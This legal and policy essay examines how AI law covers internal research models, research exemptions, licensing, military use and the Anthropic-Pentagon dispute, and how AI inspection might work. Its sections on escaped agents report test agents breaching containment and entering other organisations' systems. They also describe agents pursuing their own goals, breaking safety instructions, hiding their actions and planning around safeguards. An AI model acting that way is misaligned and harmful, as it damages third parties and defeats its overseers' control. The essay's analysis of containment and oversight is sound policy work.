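Outsiders can't see how a company uses a model internally, so regulators need employees to tell them when something is wrong. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, but it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed a research model behaving strangely while it wrote code might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

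Computer-crime law applies whether or not anyone has sold the model. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the breach of Hugging Face, alleging a violation of California's computer-crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Such laws usually apply only if someone entered a system knowingly or intentionally. A court may be reluctant to find that a company did so when its agent acted against its wishes.

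Negligence is a more natural fit, because a victim needs to show only that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. Courts can handle an ordinary data breach this way. They are less useful against a disaster larger than the company can pay for. Suppose that better isolation of test environments costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by half a percentage point. The expected benefit to society is

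$$0.005 \times \$1\ \text{trillion} = \$5\ \text{billion}$$

so the money is well spent. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that in court, and its own expected saving is only $500 million. If lawsuits were its only concern, it would skip the precaution.

Consumer law might also apply before a model is sold. Bot Mutiny reports that the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a company that publishes a safety framework and ignores it internally might be liable even if it never sells the model. But a company can reduce this legal risk by promising less.

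### The EU's two research exemptions

The AI Act contains two exemptions that a developer might use for its internal work. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", but not testing in real-world conditions.

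Article 2(6) covers only models whose sole purpose is scientific research, so the example developer would struggle to use it because its researchers are building the next commercial model. If staff also used the research model to answer customers' emails, research would clearly not be its sole purpose. Article 2(8) fits better because it also covers product development.

Under Recital 97 in the Act's introduction, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a developer's own model if the developer uses it only for internal processes, those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are unaffected. The example developer clearly meets the first condition. The second is arguable, because the next commercial model may depend on code and experiments that the research model produced.

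These exemptions can protect developers most when they keep their models private. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act wasn't written with normal academic practice in mind. It warns that researchers may become liable under the Act by publishing models alongside their papers on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face, as they often do. A university could therefore have duties for a modest model that anyone can examine, while a company has none for a far more powerful model that it keeps private.

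### Agents that left the test environment

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

The Commission's AI Office began with a general inquiry, sending its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office, held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission.

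The panel then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked both companies to report every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient.

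Lawyers dispute whether the office can act on what it learns. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service. An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU.

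Scannell has the better reading of Article 2(8). A company places a model on the market by supplying it to someone in the course of business, and a company whose agent breaks into a server hasn't supplied anything. The exception for real-world testing doesn't help the Commission much, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. The comparison with a virus is a good argument for a law on escapes, but it doesn't show that the AI Act covers them.

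The Commission may have a stronger argument because the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that arise from development. This duty would mean little if all development were exempt. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell such models in Europe, so they can't claim that the chapter on general-purpose models doesn't apply to them. According to Stanciuc's account of Bloomberg's report of 4 December, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

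But that duty concerns particular models. The Commission's case would be strong if the agent ran on a model already on sale, because Article 2(8) exempts only work done before a sale. It would be weaker for a model the company never meant to sell, such as the internal research model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. If the Commission opens formal investigations in December or January, as Bloomberg reported it might, the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide how far the exemption goes.

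### Keeping the strongest models inside

A gap in the rules for unreleased models mattered less when developers released their best models soon after finishing them. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 24 November that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new models altogether.

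The sources are anonymous, and their views don't prove that any particular model is dangerous. Neither company has announced that it will keep its best models internal. But the debate shows that a developer might do so for safety reasons, with no wish to avoid regulation, and a rule triggered by a sale still wouldn't apply to those models.

When a company keeps a model internal, criminals can't buy access to it and the company knows who its users are. But that doesn't protect against a model that escapes during a test. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged, and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

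Companies could also earn money from a model they never release. Mills describes the idea of companies keeping the most advanced AI in-house and selling products based on it for business, science and mathematics. The example developer might use its research model to design a drug and sell only the design. The FDA would review the drug but would have little reason to examine the model. In Europe, selling the design would weaken the developer's claim under Recital 97 that the model wasn't essential to providing a product to others.

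### Fields that license research

Governments already license some research before anyone sells a product. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before possessing certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus. The FBI screens the people who will have access. Inspectors can arrive without notice, and the laboratory must report any theft, loss or release. Some experiments need separate approval, including certain attempts to make a pathogen resistant to drugs. These rules apply because the laboratory has the pathogen, whatever it plans to do with it.

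Registration doesn't prevent every accident. In 2015 the US military discovered that an army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade. Its staff believed the spores were dead because they had treated them with radiation, but the procedure they followed didn't work reliably. An AI developer might similarly trust a test environment that a new model can escape.

In the United States, an ethics committee must normally approve a study on human subjects in advance if the federal government funds it or if it supports an application to the FDA. In 2012 Facebook changed what nearly 700,000 users saw in their news feeds to find out whether this affected their moods. Facebook paid for the experiment, so the federal rule didn't require it to seek approval. Frontier developers also pay for most of their own research, so a rule attached to public grants wouldn't cover most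 of it.

Britain's law on animal experiments requires separate licences for the establishment, the project and the person doing the work. Under a similar AI law, a regulator could approve a company's security once, approve each very large training run separately, and require background checks for staff who can copy the model's weights. The company then wouldn't need permission for every small experiment.

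At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, called for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). An AI regulator deciding whether to allow a training run would have no equivalent of the list of known disease-causing organisms that a pathogen regulator can start from.

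### Research freedom and inspection

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be free of constraint, and there are also practical reasons to be cautious about licensing it. Officials are bad at predicting which unusual ideas will succeed, and months of paperwork burden a new laboratory more than a large company. Safety researchers also need to provoke dangerous behaviour to learn how to prevent it, and the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to do this. The agents that breached Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time, but a rule that made such tests rarer could leave everyone less safe. It would be better to regulate how companies contain the models they test.

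Containment is also easier to inspect than many other safeguards. An inspector can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet, who receives an alert when an agent finds one, and how quickly staff can shut the agent down. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says the immediate lesson of the Hugging Face breach is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. A competent inspection beforehand might have found some of those weaknesses.

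The panel also warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It considers this problem graver, and inspectors could do much less about it. A checklist won't reveal such behavior, so inspectors would need to run their own tests and read long records of the model's work. A model that understood the safeguards might still plan around them. Inspectors would also see research methods that competitors would pay a great deal to learn.

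Research would also be difficult to distinguish from use. The example developer's researchers may ask the model to fix a program in the morning and let it run experiments unattended overnight. Both tasks are internal, but the second gives the model many more chances to do harm. A licence could focus on how long agents work unsupervised and what systems they can reach, although a developer might change both every week.

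A high threshold would spare most academic research. An H200 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed would need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 3{,}600} \approx 70\ \text{million hours}$$

to reach California's threshold. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the training run would cost about $140 million, which almost no university could afford. But if the computing needed for an equally good model falls by a factor of three each year, the cost drops to about $5 million after three years, and a well-funded university group could pay that. The legislature would then have to lower the threshold and license some academic research, or leave it alone and let models as capable as today's go unlicensed.

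## Do any of these rules reach military AI?

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor (Article 2(3)). The Act's introduction explains that the EU treaties leave national security to member states, and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI also excludes national defence.

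The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. If a company sells the same system to an army and to hospitals, the Act applies to the system, though the army may still use it for military purposes. If a police force borrows an army's surveillance system, the police must make sure it complies.

### When security overrides trade promises

Trade law gives governments a similar exemption. Article XXI of GATT, the WTO's agreement on goods, lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include trade in arms, other supplies for a military establishment, and action taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". Article XIV *bis* of GATS, the agreement on services, has a similar list, so it would cover an online model supplied to an army. The main WTO rules against discrimination also do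 not apply to most of what governments buy for their own use. A defence ministry can therefore reject foreign AI for almost any reason.

Blocking a civilian product on security grounds is harder to justify. For decades, governments disagreed about whether a WTO panel could review such a claim. The first ruling came in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on the way to Central Asia. Russia argued that the panel had no power to examine the matter.

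The panel disagreed but still ruled for Russia. It held that a government decides for itself what is necessary for its security, but that a panel can check whether there really is a war or emergency. The government must also say what interest it is protecting, and the measure must have some plausible connection with that interest. The conflict between Russia and Ukraine easily met this test.

In December 2022, WTO panels used similar reasoning to rule against the United States in cases that China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had brought over American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The US government had defended the tariffs on national security grounds, but the panels found that a worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency in international relations. The US government replied that the WTO has no authority to second-guess a member's security decisions. In January 2023 it appealed to the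 WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case, so the rulings never became binding.

Suppose a country bans the example developer's chatbot because the developer also supplies a rival's army. The exception for military supplies doesn't fit well, because the banned sales are to civilians. The country would instead need to show an emergency. That would be easy during an armed conflict with the developer's home state, but fierce competition over AI probably wouldn't be enough.

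None of these exceptions puts a duty on a developer, so they can't make a military model any safer.

### What binds armed forces and their suppliers

Military AI is still subject to rules, but most of them come from the state that uses it. A defence minister can order the armed forces to stop using a model immediately. A legislature can refuse to pay for a weapon or attach conditions to the money. The laws of war require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever software they use. Many states have also agreed to review the legality of each new weapon before using it. These duties fall mainly on states and individuals, and a developer usually encounters them only when its customer asks questions about them.

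The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, and the department must test them under realistic conditions.

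The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need, and the department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, though it has to tell Congress about changes. Because the directive concerns weapons, the senior reviews wouldn't normally apply if the example developer's model only reads intelligence reports and suggests targets to an analyst.

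Procurement contracts can be far more specific, and a minister can change their standard terms quickly. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause prevents a supplier from adding its own limits.

### Anthropic's two conditions

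Anthropic refused to accept that clause. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while these limits were in place.

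In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its limits. The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work. Hegseth warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. That would imply Claude was essential, even though the "supply chain risk" label would imply it was too dangerous to use.

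Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
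|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |
| What came next | Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

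In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to defence. Her evidence included an email sent to Amodei the day after the designation, in which the official who wrote the risk assessment said they were "very close" to a deal.

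In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority saw a contract dispute and held that the department acted because Anthropic rejected a term the department considered essential. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the court's main argument for this, which is that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the department had kept offering it work until the negotiations broke down. That is good evidence about why the dispute started, but it explains less well why Hegseth's response went so far beyond ending a contract.

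The courts also disagreed about what Anthropic could do to a military user. Judge Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and it can't alter or switch off a copy of Claude that the department is already running. The appeals court considered future versions, which Anthropic shapes through training. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority thought the department couldn't be expected to keep using old versions for ever.

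Both descriptions can be true. The department and its cloud suppliers test every new version before using it, which reduces the danger, but testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, whichever company developed the model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the difference was whether officials trusted Anthropic.

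Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought Congress had written the 2018 law for deceptive acts such as sabotage. Anthropic, by contrast, had stated its restrictions openly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words supported a different reading. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

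### Can a supplier's conditions hold?

Anthropic kept its two prohibitions on how the department could use Claude, but it lost the customer and couldn't stop the department from pursuing the same purposes with another company's model. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a defence deal within hours of the break. A supplier's limit restrains an army only if every good alternative has the same limit, or if switching takes so long that the army gives in.

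The price of refusing was also much higher than the value of the contract. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic's evidence, which the government didn't rebut, was that reinstating all the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Taking the lowest figure that fits those words, the ratio is

$$\frac{\$2\ \text{billion}}{\$0.1\ \text{billion}} = 20$$

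A developer that cared only about money would have given in. Most of the threatened loss came from other customers, who might leave because they also worked for the military. The government later narrowed the threat in court, saying that contractors could still use Claude for non-defence work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*. If Judge Lin's ruling survives, a future government could drop a supplier over the conditions it sets but couldn't easily drive away the supplier's other customers.

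The government has a serious argument that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the head of an AI company. Amodei himself accepted that the department makes military decisions. But an "all lawful uses" clause makes the law the only outside limit on what the military does with a model, and Congress hasn't passed a general law on autonomous weapons. If Congress prohibited the two uses, the clause would exclude them for every supplier, and no company would have to risk its business to refuse them.

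### One model, two customers

The example developer sells its general-purpose model to civilians in the EU and to a defence ministry, which runs a copy on its own closed network. The developer's duties depend on whether a rule covers the model or its use.

| Rule | What happens when the ministry uses the model |
|---|---|
| EU duties to document, evaluate and secure the model | They continue, because the developer also sells the model to civilians |
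| EU rules for high-risk systems | They don't apply to a system the ministry uses only for defence |
| California's safety framework, if the developer is covered | It continues, because a large training run triggers it |
| Reports of serious incidents | The duty remains for the civilian model, but the developer may never hear of a military incident |
| An order to withdraw the model from the EU market | Civilian sales stop, while the ministry keeps its copy |
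| Export controls | They may apply if the ministry is foreign, and more strictly if the developer adapts the model for weapons |
| Limits in the sales contract | They last only while the ministry agrees to them |

A defence ministry gets some benefit from civilian regulation. If the developer has tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons and has protected its weights from theft, the military copy starts out with the same advantages. But civilian tests wouldn't show how well the model distinguishes a soldier from a farmer in poor light. Only the ministry can test that properly, and it may keep the results secret.

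Versions of AI models built for defence ministries may also lack civilian safeguards. Judge Lin's order describes special versions of Claude for national security customers. In these versions, a monitoring tool records risk scores that Anthropic can't read, and it can't intervene when a user does something harmful. Developers have good reasons to build such versions, because a model that refuses to discuss weapons is of little use to people who study them for a living. The commercial version had refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem.

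If the developer trained a separate model and supplied it only to the ministry, most of the EU duties would probably not apply. This is not entirely clear, because the military exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, while the research exemption in Article 2(6) mentions both. A developer could reasonably argue that legislators meant the military exclusion to cover the model inside an excluded system. A developer with only one model for the military and civilian markets can't use this argument.

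### Chemical weapons and ordinary factories

Arms control has dealt with dual-use products before. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient in some inks and dyes, and a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in a single step. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from making or using chemical weapons, and applies to their armies as well as their factories. The ban covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, so a new poison made for that purpose is illegal even if nobody has listed it.

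Inspectors also use the lists to decide where to look. A factory has to declare its thiodiglycol if it makes, processes or uses more than one tonne a year. Above ten tonnes, it can expect routine visits from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which gives the government at least 48 hours' notice. Inspectors compare records with equipment and can take samples. The rules let a company protect trade secrets unrelated to the inspection.

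The convention also restricts trade with non-members, much as the ozone treaty does. Since 2000, it has barred members from trading thiodiglycol with them. Non-members can buy some more common chemicals only if they certify that they won't use them for weapons. A country with a chemical industry thus has a commercial reason to join and admit inspectors. The convention has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. Trade can't fully explain why so many countries joined, since many had no chemical weapons and little industry to protect.

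By July 2023, members had destroyed all 72,000 tonnes of the weapons they had declared, though the original deadline was 2007. The record on undeclared weapons is worse. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks in 2017 and 2018. The penalty for killing civilians with nerve gas was mild. The other members eventually suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

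Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country. No member is known to have done so, even after Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. Governments may fear that an inspection would find nothing, or that the accused country would demand one in return.

The convention still compares well with the treaty on biological weapons, which has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues write that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposed verification system, partly to protect companies' secrets. AI developers would raise the same objection, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that careful rules on inspectors' access can meet much of it.

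### What would an AI inspector look for?

Inspectors at a chemical plant can compare what went in with what came out. If a factory bought 100 tonnes of an ingredient and its products account for only 80, somebody has to explain the other 20. An AI inspector could do something similar with computing. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H200 chips and runs them at 40 per cent of their top speed for 90 days. They perform

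$$10{,}000 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. If the operator's records account for only $2 \times 10^{25}$, about a third of the computing is missing. The operator might have used it to serve customers, or to train a model it hadn't declared. Logs and a visit could help to settle which.

This check is poor at detecting the step that matters most for weapons, which is adapting a finished civilian model to choose targets. That might take a thousandth of the computing used to train the model. The same data centre could do it in about two hours, which no inspector would notice in 90 days of records. The ministry could also do it on its own computers, with a legally bought copy of the weights.

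An AI equivalent of the chemical convention would therefore have to inspect several things. It could count chips and large training runs in civilian data centres, and use digital fingerprints to check which models a developer had supplied to a ministry. To enforce a limit on autonomous weapons, it would also have to examine the weapons themselves. Two drones may look identical even though one waits for a person to approve each attack and the other doesn't. The difference may be a single software setting, which the owner can change after the inspector leaves. Tamper-proof logs might show afterwards who approved an attack, but an army at war would be very reluctant to share them.

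Possession is also weaker evidence of a violation for AI than for chemical weapons. Nobody needs a stock of mustard gas for civilian purposes, so inspectors who find one have found a violation. A powerful model on a military network could be used to plan food deliveries. Inspectors would have to learn what soldiers asked it to do, which is among the information armies guard most closely.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

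No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked on a draft that would ban autonomous weapons nobody can use lawfully and put conditions on the rest. The group's mandate was to finish in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026.

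The group decides by consensus, so one military power can block a text that nearly everyone else supports. Supporters of a treaty have therefore turned to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In December 2024, 166 countries backed a resolution calling for further talks in New York, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. A year later, the United States joined the countries opposing a similar resolution. The Assembly can start negotiations without these countries, but it can't make them sign any resulting treaty.

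A treaty would bind governments and affect developers through their contracts. If the example developer's home state agreed never to use weapons without human control and wrote that into its own law, an "all lawful uses" clause would no longer cover such weapons, so the developer wouldn't need its own condition excluding them. Much would depend on the definition of human control, because a state could claim that a person who approves 100 targets in a minute is exercising control.

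### Civilian rules first?

Trager and colleagues left military AI out of their plan for certifying countries. They argue that private companies do most frontier development, that serious risks will probably appear there first, and that military agreements will take longer. Governments could also use civilian rules to test methods that they might later apply to their armed forces. For example, inspectors who had learned to check a company's training runs would know how to check those at a defence laboratory, if its government allowed it.

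The way defence ministries buy AI strengthens the case for regulating commercial models without waiting for a military treaty. If an army's model began as a commercial one, rules on training and security have already affected it. Waiting would leave both the commercial and military versions unregulated.

But a military exemption also gives governments a way to remove projects from regulation. A company that didn't want inspectors to see a training run could ask the defence ministry to sponsor the run. Trager and colleagues leave some doubt about which AI counts as military. They define civilian AI as everything except what people build "under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes, but they also base the distinction on how people apply the technology. If the ministry uses the example developer's model, the model is civilian by the first test but military by the second.

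Nuclear history gives each side some support. Since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material. Far fewer countries have the bomb than many people feared in the 1960s, and the inspections probably helped. But the five recognised nuclear powers still have their arsenals, although the treaty obliges them to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Rules on civilian AI might likewise slow the spread of dangerous models without restraining the armies that already have them.

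A narrower exemption would reduce that danger. A law could require every large training run to meet the same rules on security and testing, and exempt only what the armed forces later do with the model. Inspectors with security clearance could check secret projects. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members keep small quantities of nerve agent for research into protection, but they must declare the laboratory and let inspectors in.
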